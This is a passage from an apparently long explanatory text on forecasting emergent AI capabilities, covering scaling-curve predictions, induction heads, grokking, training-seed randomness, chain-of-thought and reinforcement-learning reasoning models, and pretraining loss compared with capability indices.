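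They fitted the curves to 47 weaker models, trained with no more compute than the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 (8.4 × 10²² operations), and tested them on 30 stronger ones. Four of the tasks were on Wei's list: three-digit subtraction, two-digit multiplication, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. On these tasks, models that scored only slightly above chance were often enough to predict where scores would start to rise sharply. Predictions from compute alone had much larger errors, probably because the same amount of compute produces different levels of ability in different model families.

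The researchers had to cut the compute limit to a quarter for the two arithmetic tasks because too many of the 47 weaker models already had nearly perfect scores, which would have made the prediction trivial. Two years earlier, LaMDA had needed more compute than the reduced limit to do similar sums at all.

Ruan and colleagues published their fitted curves in May 2024 and promised to check them against later models. By September they had tested 20 new models, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, and the predictions held up well. This is better evidence than most prediction studies offer, because the researchers could not adjust the curves after seeing the results. They also applied the method to early agent benchmarks, predicting GPT-4's results from models that scored more than ten points lower. That test is less persuasive because they checked the predictions on only the top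 tenth of models.

The method predicts a model's score on one test from its scores on ordinary benchmarks, so it cannot be applied directly to a model that does not exist yet. A forecaster must first predict those benchmark scores from the past trend of the model's family, and any error there carries over to the final prediction. The method also needs some models that have started to succeed at the task. If every model scores exactly at chance, many different S-curves fit the data equally well.

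A more recent study shows why the number of models matters. Steele and Katz (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models*, tested four models on puzzles that required combining facts from different parts of a set of documents. An S-curve fitted the puzzle results better than a power law, while a power law fitted better on simple look-up questions. But their S-curve had four adjustable numbers, as many as there were models. Their estimate of a threshold near 50 billion parameters also relied on a result from earlier literature, and they called the estimate highly speculative. Size was also a poor guide to performance. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 solved 33% of the puzzles on its own, while the older 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 solved 7%.

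### Predicting from fine-tuned models

Snell and colleagues tackled the hardest version of the problem, in which every available model still performs at about the level of chance. They found that fine-tuning on examples of a task lets weaker models score above chance, and that more examples extend this to even weaker models. A model that fails a task when it sees a few examples in the prompt may succeed after training on several hundred. A forecaster can measure how the capability needed to beat chance changes as fewer examples are used, then estimate what it would be without fine-tuning.

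They described the score at a given pretraining loss L as

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

B is the score for guessing, E is the loss at which the score begins to rise, and A is how fast it rises after that. Above E the score stays at B. They then assumed that E depends on the number of fine-tuning examples D:

E = k × (log D)^a + C

The researchers fine-tune models on different amounts of data to find k, a and C. They then set D to the small number of examples in an ordinary prompt to predict the take-off point.

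Snell and colleagues tested their predictions on OpenLLaMA, an open family whose developers had saved copies of each model at many stages of training. They based the predictions on copies of the 3-billion-parameter model, all of which scored close to chance, and used the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models to check where scores actually began to rise sharply. On all four benchmarks, the predicted loss at that point was within 0.1 of the true value. They then repeated the test without the copies from later in training to find out how early they could have made the predictions.

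| Benchmark | Subject | How far ahead the method worked, in training compute |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Academic and professional questions | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | School mathematics problems | 3.9 times |
| CoLA | Whether a sentence is grammatical | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday knowledge | 1.9 times |

These distances are short. The largest GPT-3 model used nearly 14 times the compute of the second largest, and the largest PaLM model used eight times as much as the largest GPT-3. OpenAI had predicted some of GPT-4's abilities from models that used a thousandth of its compute, as Snell and colleagues acknowledged, but only for tasks on which the small models already had some success.

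An error of 0.1 in the loss can also matter, since GPT-3 and Chinchilla differ by only about 0.065 in the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, although losses on different texts are not strictly comparable. The forecasts may also look better than they would in real use, because Snell and colleagues compared several formulas for E on the same four benchmarks, with the right answers available, and the one they chose generally did best. On GSM8K, one forecast between two successful ones narrowly missed.

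Snell and colleagues also made a forecast for APPS, a harder benchmark of programming problems. The versions of Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters each solved 0.04% of the problems, and the version with 70 billion solved 0.16%. After fine-tuning all three, they predicted that the score would start rising sharply at around 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. They could not check this, because doing so would require a larger model trained on the same data as Llama 2.

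The method depends on fine-tuning having a regular effect, and Snell and colleagues could not explain why it does. Fine-tuning might speed up a change inside the network that more pretraining would eventually have produced, or it might bring out an ability that the network already has but does not use when it is only prompted. A model that scores at chance would not yet have the ability in the first case but would have it in the second, and researchers cannot tell which is true from its test results alone.

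## 2022 to 2026: what happens inside a network when an ability appears

Test scores alone cannot show whether anything changes abruptly inside a model. To find out, researchers save copies of a network, called checkpoints, at many points in training and examine the calculations inside each one. They have done this mostly with small networks and simple skills, and have found abrupt changes in some cases but not in others.

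### Induction heads

GPT-3 could pick up a task from examples in its prompt. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, traced at least part of this ability to a pair of attention heads, the name for a transformer's parallel attention calculations. Suppose a text has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and the latest word is "Mrs" again. If each word is one token, the pair works like this:

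1. In one layer, the first head copies information from each token to the token after it. The position of "Dursley" now also holds the information that "Mrs" came just before.
2. In a later layer, the second head compares the query at the new "Mrs" with keys that contain this information. The best match is "Dursley", the word that followed "Mrs" last time, so it gets most of the weight.
3. The second head passes "Dursley" on, which makes it more likely as the next word.

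The second head, called an induction head, follows the rule [A][B] … [A] → [B]. The rule works for any A and B, including pairs that never occurred in training, so Olsson and colleagues tested for induction heads by showing a model the same random string of tokens twice.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" (2022) followed 34 transformers through training and measured how much each one gained from context by subtracting the loss on the 500th token of a text from the loss on the 50th. The difference was below 0.15 until the models had trained on about 2.5 billion tokens, reached about 0.4 by 5 billion, and hardly changed after that. A difference of 0.4 means the model typically gives the right token a probability about 1.5 times as high (e^0.4) late in the text as it does early on. Induction heads, which are attention heads that continue repeated sequences, formed in the same window.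 The pretraining loss also fell more steeply for a short stretch than before or after, which shows as a bump in the loss curve.

Some predictions got worse once models had formed induction heads. In the opening of the first Harry Potter book, "Mrs Potter" appears after two mentions of "Mrs Dursley", and these models wrongly predicted "Dursley" again, which is the mistake the copying rule should produce.

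There is also evidence that induction heads cause the improvement. The circuit needs two layers, and one-layer transformers never improved in this way. Olsson and colleagues then changed the design by mixing part of the previous token's key into each token's key, so that a single layer could form the circuit. With this change, one-layer models improved too, and deeper ones improved earlier. In small models made only of attention layers, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all of the gain from context. The evidence for large models is weaker, because the researchers had only 15 checkpoints for each and did not remove any heads. Some broader change, such as the network learning to combine its layers, might have produced both the heads and the improvement.

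This change of mechanism takes perhaps 1 or 2% of a large model's training. But it happened in models of every size with at least two layers, and they all eventually gained about the same amount from context, so someone comparing only finished models would not have seen a jump.

### Grokking

A network can also memorise its training examples and learn the general rule much later. Power, Burda and colleagues named this pattern in *Grokking* (2022), after finding it in small transformers trained on tables of arithmetic. One table was for division modulo 97, which works like arithmetic on a clock with 97 hours. The network saw half of the table, with each number as an arbitrary symbol, and had to fill in the rest. It got nearly all the training half right within 1,000 steps. It barely improved on the other half until 100,000 steps, and it needed almost a million to get nearly all of that half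 right.

The delay depends on the amount of data. Power and colleagues found that on another table, when the network saw only 25 to 30% of the entries, removing one more percentage point made generalisation take 40 to 50% longer. With plenty of data, the network's accuracy on the entries it had seen and those it hadn't rose more or less together.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what one such network had learned. It added numbers modulo 113, so that 60 + 70 gives 17, and it trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The finished network treats each number as an angle on a circle and adds two numbers by combining their rotations. For a frequency k, the number a becomes the angle 2πka/113, and the network combines the sines and cosines of two angles with the school identity

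cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

It then scores every possible answer c by adding up

cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

over five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. When c is the right answer, every cosine is 1, and the total is 5 if the frequencies count equally. For an answer that is off by one, the cosines are 0.71, −0.37, −0.65, −0.69 and −0.97, which add up to about −2. With a single frequency of 1, the wrong answer would score 0.998 against 1, and the network could hardly tell them apart.

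Removing any of the five frequencies from the network's output made its performance considerably worse, while removing all the others reduced its loss by 70%. This is strong evidence that the network uses this method.

Nanda and colleagues knew which method the trained network used, so they could look for it in earlier checkpoints. They measured how well each checkpoint did using only the five frequencies, and how well it did on its training pairs without them.

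| Epochs | Training pairs | New pairs | Inside the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | Becomes accurate | Poor | Memorises the answers |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Accurate | Still poor | The circular method gradually takes over |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Accurate | Suddenly becomes accurate | The memorised answers fade |

The new method therefore grew for about 8,000 epochs before the score on new pairs improved. Nanda and colleagues think that weight decay, a training rule that keeps shrinking the weights, drives the process, because the circular method needs smaller weights than memorising does. Their networks did not grok without weight decay or something similar. Weight decay may not be the whole explanation, since Power's most extreme example did not use it.

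Grokking is partly a product of tiny datasets and long training. *Omnigrok* (2022) also reports it for images, film reviews and molecules, but the effect was weaker and needed a somewhat unusual training set-up. Nanda's measures can be used only if the finished algorithm is already known. Even with them, the researchers had no general way to predict when the score would jump.

### Many small jumps and one smooth curve

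If networks acquire skills abruptly, the pretraining loss should perhaps be jagged, but it falls along a smooth power law. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, offered a way to reconcile the two. They suppose that knowledge comes in separate pieces, called quanta, each of which a network either has or lacks. Networks learn the most frequently useful pieces first, and the share of predictions that need piece number k falls as a power of k:

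p(k) ∝ 1 / k^(α + 1)

After a network has learned n pieces, the loss it could still remove is roughly proportional to 1/n^α.

In a toy example with α = 1, p(k) is 0.608/k². Each prediction requires exactly one skill, and its loss is 0 if the network has that skill and 1 if it doesn't.

| Skills learned | Share of predictions that need the newest skill | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.8% | 0.392 |
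| 2 | 15.2% | 0.240 |
| 4 | 3.8% | 0.135 |
| 8 | 0.95% | 0.071 |
| 16 | 0.24% | 0.037 |
| 32 | 0.06% | 0.019 |

After the first few rows, doubling the number of skills roughly halves the loss, which is a smooth power law. But each skill arrived all at once. The sixteenth lowered the average loss by only 0.0024, yet someone who needed it would have seen the network go from complete failure to complete success. For real language models α is about 0.08, so doubling the number of skills would reduce the removable loss by only about 5%.

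Michaud and colleagues built a dataset of 500 subtasks, some much more common than others. In each subtask, the network had to determine whether three particular bits out of 100 added up to an even or an odd number. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped, at different times for different subtasks, and the overall loss followed a power law.

Real text fits the theory less well. Michaud and colleagues examined the loss on about 10 million individual tokens for seven sizes of Pythia, a family of openly available language models. For some tokens the loss fell sharply at one size, but for most it fell at several. The theory can explain this if most predictions draw on several skills, but it could then explain almost any curve. The researchers conceded that it might be simpler to assume that learning is smooth underneath. They also suspected that some of the sharp drops were noise,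 since they had only one training run per size.

Later theories kept some parts of the quantization model and changed others. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives the power law of subtasks from assumptions about the data, but suggests that networks learn these subtasks gradually and in parallel. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the quantization model accurately predicts how loss falls with the number of parameters, but usually underestimates how fast it falls with training steps.

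### The role of chance

A network starts with random weights and sees its training data in random order. A number called the seed fixes both. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers with hundreds of different seeds to see how much luck affected the outcome. For one task, they trained networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At each network size, they trained 200 networks that differed only in their seeds. At many sizes, some networks did well on the longer sums and others failed, forming two distinct groups.

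Variation between training runs can make gradual progress look sudden. Suppose that 10%, 40%, 70% and 95% of runs succeed at four increasing network sizes, and that a successful run scores 90 and a failed one 0. The average score rises steadily, from 9 to 36, 63 and 86. A researcher who trains one network at each size has a 36% chance of getting 0, 0, 90, 90, which looks like a threshold between the second size and the third, and a 10% chance of getting 0, 90, 0, 90. In real training runs with different random seeds, Zhao and colleagues could pick out one series of networks that improved smoothly and another that jumped.

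There was one abrupt change with size. No network generalised to longer sums until it had at least three layers, or two attention heads per layer when width was varied instead. At that point some runs succeeded, forming a group separate from the failures, but most runs did not succeed until the networks were larger. An ability can therefore become possible at a size well below the one at which a single run is likely to show it.

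The two groups remained when the researchers used a continuous measure, the loss on the worst token of each answer, so all-or-nothing scoring does not explain them.

Training a large language model 80 times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues approximated it. They took Qwen2.5, an open model with 500 million parameters, replaced its last attention layer and output layer with random weights, and trained it further on news mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test. They repeated this with 80 random seeds. When MMLU made up 5% of the data, most of the models scored close to zero. At 10%, they split into one group near zero and another at or above the 25% expected from guessing. Above 20%, all 80 scored around 25% or higher. A score near zero means that the model did not answer in the multiple-choice format, so the models mainly learned or failed to learn the format, rather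 than the subjects.

Chance can also determine which method a network learns. In another experiment, transformers learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted two rules. The correct rule in English moves the main verb's auxiliary. The other rule moves the first auxiliary, which turns "the dog that is barking has eaten" into "is the dog that barking has eaten?" On examples that separated the rules, three-layer networks mostly scored around 70%. Most six-layer networks scored 100% because they consistently applied the correct rule, and some scored zero because they consistently applied the wrong one.

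### The 2026 attention-pattern experiments

Zhao and colleagues mostly compared networks at the end of training. In June 2026, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues studied when an ability appears during training and what changes inside the model at that moment (*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*). They used Pythia models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. Each size had ten versions trained from different random seeds, with 154 checkpoints per version.

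They tested four skills, mainly with one example of each:

- finishing the second copy of a string that has already appeared once in the prompt
- completing a word that appeared earlier, such as "attention" after "atten"
- continuing a numbered list
- working out who receives something, as in "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary"

The researchers counted a model as having acquired a skill if its most likely prediction at the end of training was the right token. They then searched its checkpoints for the first one that met this criterion.

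On the string-copying task, all ten models succeeded at both 160 million and 410 million parameters, but some smaller models never did. Models that differed only in their random seeds acquired the same skill at very different points in training. On average, larger models acquired each skill earlier. Identifying the recipient was harder, and at around 124 million parameters, the models trained from most seeds still often failed.

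The probability of the right token stayed very low, then rose sharply between two neighbouring checkpoints. Probability is continuous, so this jump does not come from all-or-nothing scoring. Later checkpoints are 1,000 training steps (about two billion tokens) apart, or roughly 0.7% of training, so the change could still be gradual on a finer scale.

To find out what had changed, Baherwani and colleagues compared the first checkpoint that succeeded with the one just before it. They ran the same prompt through both and replaced one head's attention weights in the earlier model with those from the later model. They kept everything else in the earlier model the same, including the values that the weights multiply. In the calculation for "Anna dropped the glass and it", this would change how much weight "glass" gets but not the numbers stored for "glass".

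They did this for each head separately and picked the 16 that most raised the probability of the right answer. Copying the attention pattern of one head was usually not enough, but copying several at once recovered most of the difference between the two checkpoints and enabled the earlier model to do the task. In string copying, two of the important heads spread their attention almost evenly in the earlier checkpoint. By the later one, they had the patterns of an induction circuit, with one attending to the previous token and the other to the token to copy.

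Fine-tuning experiments had left open whether a model that fails a task lacks the ability or just does not use it. For these skills the answer seems to lie in between, because the earlier checkpoint already had most of what the skills required but did not yet pick out the right tokens.

The experiment has some weaknesses. The researchers excluded heads whose weight was shifting towards the first token of the prompt, because those patterns were hard to interpret. Skills also appeared at different times for different examples of the same task. In the 410-million-parameter models, the lists of 16 important heads for two copying examples shared only about six heads, although chance would give one or two. "Copying" may therefore be several overlapping skills.

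Baherwani and colleagues also studied artificial tasks in which they knew the correct attention pattern. In one, each bit of the output depended on three particular bits of a 16-bit input. A small transformer made no progress for long stretches, then suddenly learned the rule for one bit, then another. When the researchers nudged the attention weights towards the correct positions, the network learned smoothly and almost at once, so the main difficulty had been finding which bits to attend to.

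The task was hardest when each new bit depended on about half of the old ones. There are 560 ways to choose three bits out of 16, but 12,870 ways to choose eight, and about 600 million ways to choose 16 out of 32. With 32 bits, the networks learned almost nothing in 10,000 steps except the simplest patterns, in which each new bit depended on a single old bit or on all of them.

This may explain why larger models acquire such skills earlier. Adding attention heads helped, possibly because each head is another chance to find the pattern. But adding layers made the networks worse at this task, so more parameters do not always help.

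### Larger models and broader abilities

All the Pythia models in these experiments had fewer than a billion parameters, and the skills were basic. GPT-3 was more than 400 times the size of the largest one. Nobody has shown that a frontier model's broad abilities, such as writing software or planning a project, appear this way.

Broad abilities may well develop differently, because they depend on many skills. In the quantization model, even if each skill appears suddenly, a task improves gradually when its skills are learned at widely separated stages and sharply when they are learned close together. To predict which will happen, a forecaster would need to know what skills the task requires and how often each is useful in the training data. No one has this information for software engineering.

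Developers also cannot afford to train a frontier model dozens of times with different seeds, so they cannot tell how much of its performance is luck. The same doubt applies to older results. For example, OpenAI published only one GPT-3 model at each size, so it is impossible to know whether the jump in two-digit addition would have appeared at a different size with another seed.

Developers could in principle watch for new mechanisms during training and intervene if a dangerous ability began to form. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a procedure in which developers set limits on a chosen measure in advance, track it at each checkpoint, change the training if the model exceeds a limit, and test again. They report that researchers have demonstrated individual steps, but that no published system carries out the whole procedure at scale.

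## 2022 to 2025: models that reason before they answer

In 2022 researchers found that a large language model could solve many more mathematics problems if it wrote out its working before answering. They changed only the prompt, not the model's parameters. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) named the technique in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. A chain of thought is a series of intermediate steps, in ordinary language, that leads to an answer.

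### Writing out the steps

One example of chain-of-thought prompting uses a problem about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. An ordinary few-shot prompt showed the model a similar problem, about tennis balls, followed by only the answer, and the model answered 27. The chain-of-thought prompt also included the working for the tennis-ball problem. The model then wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and correctly answered 9.

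A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how much it can calculate before it must produce the next token. To answer the apple problem immediately, it has to do the subtraction and the addition in a single pass through those layers. If it writes down the 3 first, attention can retrieve that number from the text, and the model only has to calculate 3 + 6.

Eight worked examples in the prompt raised the score of the largest version of Google's PaLM on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from about 18% to 57%. The best earlier system, a GPT-3 fine-tuned on such problems and paired with a separate answer checker, had scored 55%. On one-step problems, writing out the working helped very little and sometimes made results worse.

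Wei and colleagues tested other explanations for the gain. They had the model write a row of dots as long as the equation it needed, which gave it more computation but no intermediate results. It did about as well as when it answered directly. Giving its reasoning after the answer was no better than answering directly either, so the worked examples were not just reminding it of relevant knowledge. Writing only an equation was enough for one- and two-step problems but hardly helped on GSM8K, where the difficult part is turning the story into an equation.

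"Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models" reports a manual check of 100 solutions by Google's LaMDA. The reasoning was sound in 48 of the 50 that reached the right answer. Of the 50 that reached a wrong answer, 23 were almost right, with a slip in arithmetic or one missing step.

The technique helped only models with around 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than when they answered directly. All-or-nothing scoring probably makes this threshold look sharper than it is, since one wrong step usually makes the final answer wrong.

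### Training on checkable answers

Prompting makes a model imitate a few worked examples. Reinforcement learning can instead reward it for any reasoning that ends in the right answer, so nobody has to write or grade the reasoning. This is practical in mathematics and programming, because a simple program can compare the model's final answer with the known one or run its code on test cases.

OpenAI released the first well-known model of this kind, o1, in September 2024 but did not publish its training method. The Chinese company DeepSeek described its own in January 2025. Its experimental model DeepSeek-R1-Zero started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had been through pretraining only. The training repeated this loop:

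1. The model receives a problem, with an instruction to write its reasoning and then a final answer.
2. It writes a group of attempts. They differ because the model picks each token at random, according to its probabilities.
3. A program rewards each attempt for a correct final answer and for following the required format.
4. The program compares each attempt's reward r with the rest of the group by calculating A = (r − group average) / (group standard deviation).
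5. Training makes every token more likely in attempts with a positive A and less likely in those with a negative A. Limits on each update keep the model from changing too much at once.

Suppose the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and 4 of 16 attempts are right. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so A is 1.73 for each right attempt and −0.58 for each wrong one. If only one attempt is right, its A is 3.87, so a rare success counts for more. If all 16 are wrong, A is zero for every attempt and the model learns nothing from the problem, the same difficulty DQN had with *Montezuma's Revenge*.

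DeepSeek tracked R1-Zero's progress on the 2024 problems from AIME, an American contest for strong school students. The model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 71.0% over thousands of training steps. Taking the most common of 64 answers to each problem raised accuracy to 86.7%. The 55-point gain from training is far too large to be luck, even on a test with only 30 problems.

R1-Zero's answers also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and it increasingly rechecked earlier steps, although nobody had shown it examples of this. DeepSeek presented the change as a discovery by the model. Liu, Chen and others disputed this in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), having found similar self-checking in DeepSeek-V3-Base's answers. They also traced part of the growth in length to a flaw in the training formula, which spread the penalty for a wrong answer over all its tokens and so penalised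 long wrong answers less per token.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between languages. For the finished model, DeepSeek-R1, the company first fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand readable solutions and then applied reinforcement learning. R1 scored 79.8% on the same contest.

### What OpenAI reported for o1 and o3

The table compares the two reasoning models with GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model from May 2024, using the company's own results for a single attempt per problem.

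| Test | GPT-4o | o1 (September 2024) | o3 (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 12% | 74% | 92% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 51% | 77% | 83% |

OpenAI reported that o1's accuracy on AIME rose steadily with the logarithm of compute, both when the company trained the model for longer and when it let the model reason for longer before answering. Earlier forecasts had mostly ignored these two ways of scaling compute.

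The result that attracted the most attention came from ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that François Chollet designed in 2019 to test whether a system can adapt to unfamiliar problems. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. GPT-4o scored 5%. In December 2024 a preview version of o3 scored 75.7% on 100 puzzles that OpenAI had not seen, and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute, an average gain of about 1.6 points for each doubling of compute.

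This was a new range of tasks, with some qualifications. OpenAI had trained the preview on three quarters of the benchmark's public training puzzles. The version it released the following April was a different model, and scored 53% at its medium setting. A similar gap appeared on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI announced about 25% for the preview, while Epoch AI measured about 10% for the released model on a somewhat different selection of problems.

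### New ability, or old ability made dependable

Reinforcement learning rewards only solutions that the model already produces occasionally, so it might make those solutions more frequent without teaching the model anything new. Yue and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by giving base models and their trained versions many attempts at each problem. They measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is right. A model that solves a problem with probability p on each attempt succeeds at least once in k attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k.

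The trained models won when k was small, but the base models overtook them when k was large. Yue and colleagues found this across several model families, training algorithms and kinds of problem. A made-up test with two problems shows how it can happen:

| | Chance of solving problem A | Chance of solving problem B | Expected score, one attempt | Expected score, 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
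| Base model | 30% | 2% | 16% | 93% |
| Trained model | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Training has made the model nearly three times as good on a single attempt. It has also eliminated an unusual approach that occasionally solved problem B.

Yue and colleagues also found that the base models could already produce the trained models' lines of reasoning. They concluded that the base model sets the limit on what this training can achieve. Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's solutions, did add new patterns of reasoning. DeepSeek's results are consistent with this. A 32-billion-parameter model scored 47% on AIME when trained directly with reinforcement learning, and 73% when trained on solutions written by R1.

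Another experiment suggests that some of the gains need very little teaching. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and others rewarded a Qwen mathematics model at random, regardless of whether its answers were right. Its score on a standard test still rose by 21 points, compared with 29 when it was rewarded for correct answers. Other model families gained little or nothing from random rewards, so the result reflects Qwen's pretraining as much as reinforcement learning.

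Critics replied that pass@k gives too much credit for luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,000 random guesses at a problem have a 63% chance of including the right answer. Wen and others (2025) counted an attempt as correct only if its reasoning was also sound, and on AIME the trained model then stayed ahead even at large k. However, they used another language model to judge the reasoning. Guessing also cannot easily explain the pattern in programming, where a random answer almost never passes the tests.

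Other researchers argued that the training runs had been too short or the problems badly chosen. For *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and others at Nvidia trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science and logic. On some kinds of puzzle the original model failed however many attempts it had, and the trained one succeeded regularly. On subjects where the original was already strong, mainly mathematics, extra training added little at large k and sometimes reduced it. (The model had already learned from R1's solutions, so it was not a raw base model.)

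The order of the problems may matter too. If a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of solving a problem, only about one in 600 groups of 16 attempts will contain a success, and the model learns nothing from the rest. A curriculum, which starts with easier problems, could raise that chance before the model reaches the hard ones. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that this kind of training can take a model beyond what its base model can do.

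"Already in the base model" is also a weaker claim than it sounds, because a language model gives every possible text some probability above zero and so would eventually write any proof, given enough attempts. It matters more whether that takes a hundred attempts or more than anyone could ever run. The evidence suggests that short training runs mostly make existing abilities dependable, and that longer or better-planned ones can sometimes go further. Most of this evidence comes from models much smaller than o3, and OpenAI has not published a comparison of o3 with its base model over many attempts.

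For most users, it makes little difference whether a model gained a new ability or became more reliable at one it already had. A person with no answer key cannot tell which of a hundred answers is right, so a model that is right 2% of the time is useless to them. Once the model succeeds regularly, they can use it for a new range of tasks.

### A transition that pretraining loss missed

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the pretraining losses of the company's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and proposed loss as a shared basis for safety limits. OpenAI measured the loss, which Pachocki calls log-perplexity, on a fixed sample of its own code that the models had not been trained on.

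Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and a co-author of the 2020 scaling laws, replied on December 4 with Anthropic's losses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan also compared both companies' losses with scores on Anthropic's internal capabilities index, AECI. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, and Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, give matching figures from Kaplan's article. ("Claude 3.6" is the usual name for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.)

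| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

OpenAI's losses cannot be compared with Anthropic's because the two companies used different text. Within each company, the index rose by 10 to 22 points while the loss barely changed. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four OpenAI models but scored 12 points below o3.

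Epoch AI's public index shows the same pattern. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists GPT-4o at 128, GPT-4.5 at 137, o1 at 142 and o3 at 147. The uncertainty ranges for GPT-4.5 (131 to 139) and o3 (144 to 149) do not overlap, so their order is fairly secure. The three Claude models score 130, 134 and 142.

Pretraining loss could not have reflected the change, because developers measure it on the base model, before reinforcement learning. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), Pachocki's article also notes that chain-of-thought reasoning does not lower this loss. The loss listed for o3 is therefore that of the base model OpenAI started from. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. The rest presumably came from other refinements after pretraining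 and from the extra computation o3 uses on each answer, but the published figures do not separate these contributions.

A forecaster in early 2025 who knew the losses of all these models, but the index scores of only GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, would have predicted a score of about 128 for o3, which was 21 points too low. Between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, the loss fell by 0.028 and the score rose by 10 points, and o3's loss is only 0.002 below GPT-4o's. At the same rate, reaching o3's actual score of 149 through pretraining alone would have required a loss about 0.06 below GPT-4o's. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026. At that pace the improvement would have taken nearly three years, but o3 came out 11 months after GPT-4o. Two models are very little evidence for a conversion rate,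 but no plausible rate would predict a 22-point gain from a 0.002 fall in loss.

*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that GPT-5.2, from December 2025, has about the same loss as GPT-4, from March 2023, and concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress between them came after pretraining. The data are somewhat uncertain because the sample of code is small and because OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which affects the loss per token. The comparison of GPT-4o with o3 avoids the tokenization problem because both models came after the change.

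In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates that among open reasoning models with equally good base models, scores on Epoch's index still rise 52% as fast as those of the best open models, with a range of 35 to 75%. A forecaster who watched only the loss would therefore miss about half of the progress in open models. Ivanov is unsure whether the figure applies to the leading closed laboratories.

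The loss is still informative because it does not saturate as benchmarks do, and developers can measure it before a model has learned to use its abilities. Kaplan treats it as a rough lower bound on capability, since a better base model usually means a better finished one, but not as an upper bound. Even the lower bound is hard to interpret, because a given loss does not correspond to any particular skill. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, as saying that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's chart.

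Relying on the index alone would also be a mistake, because a forecaster who did so would have missed a large change in pretraining. OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026, while according to 机器之心 the index has not sped up nearly as much. Limits based on either measure would also give developers a reason to influence it. Kaplan argues that the loss is easier to influence, because a company can make it look worse without harming its products. Kaplan also argues that a cap on the loss would push companies towards smaller base models with heavier reinforcement learning.

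Yue's experiment suggests also tracking the gap between the share of problems a model solves in one attempt and the share it solves at least once in many attempts. In 2024 a forecaster could have given GPT-4o a hundred attempts at each of a set of hard programming problems. The problems it solved rarely, but at least once, were the ones it was most likely to solve reliably after the next round of training.

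## 2023 to January 2026: measuring how long a task agents can finish

Most jobs take several steps. A programmer fixing a bug, for example, reads the report, searches the code, tries a change, runs the tests and often has to try again. From 2023, developers tried to make language models work this way, and by early 2025 researchers had a way to measure how long a task the models could finish.

### The agent loop

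An agent of this kind combines a language model with a scaffold, an ordinary program that connects the model to tools such as a web browser or a command line. The two work in a loop:

1. The scaffold sends the model the task and a record of everything that has happened so far.
2. The model writes out some reasoning and asks for a tool, for example to open a file or run a test.
3. The scaffold runs the tool and adds the result to the record.
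4. The loop starts again. It ends when the model submits its work or reaches a limit on time or tokens.

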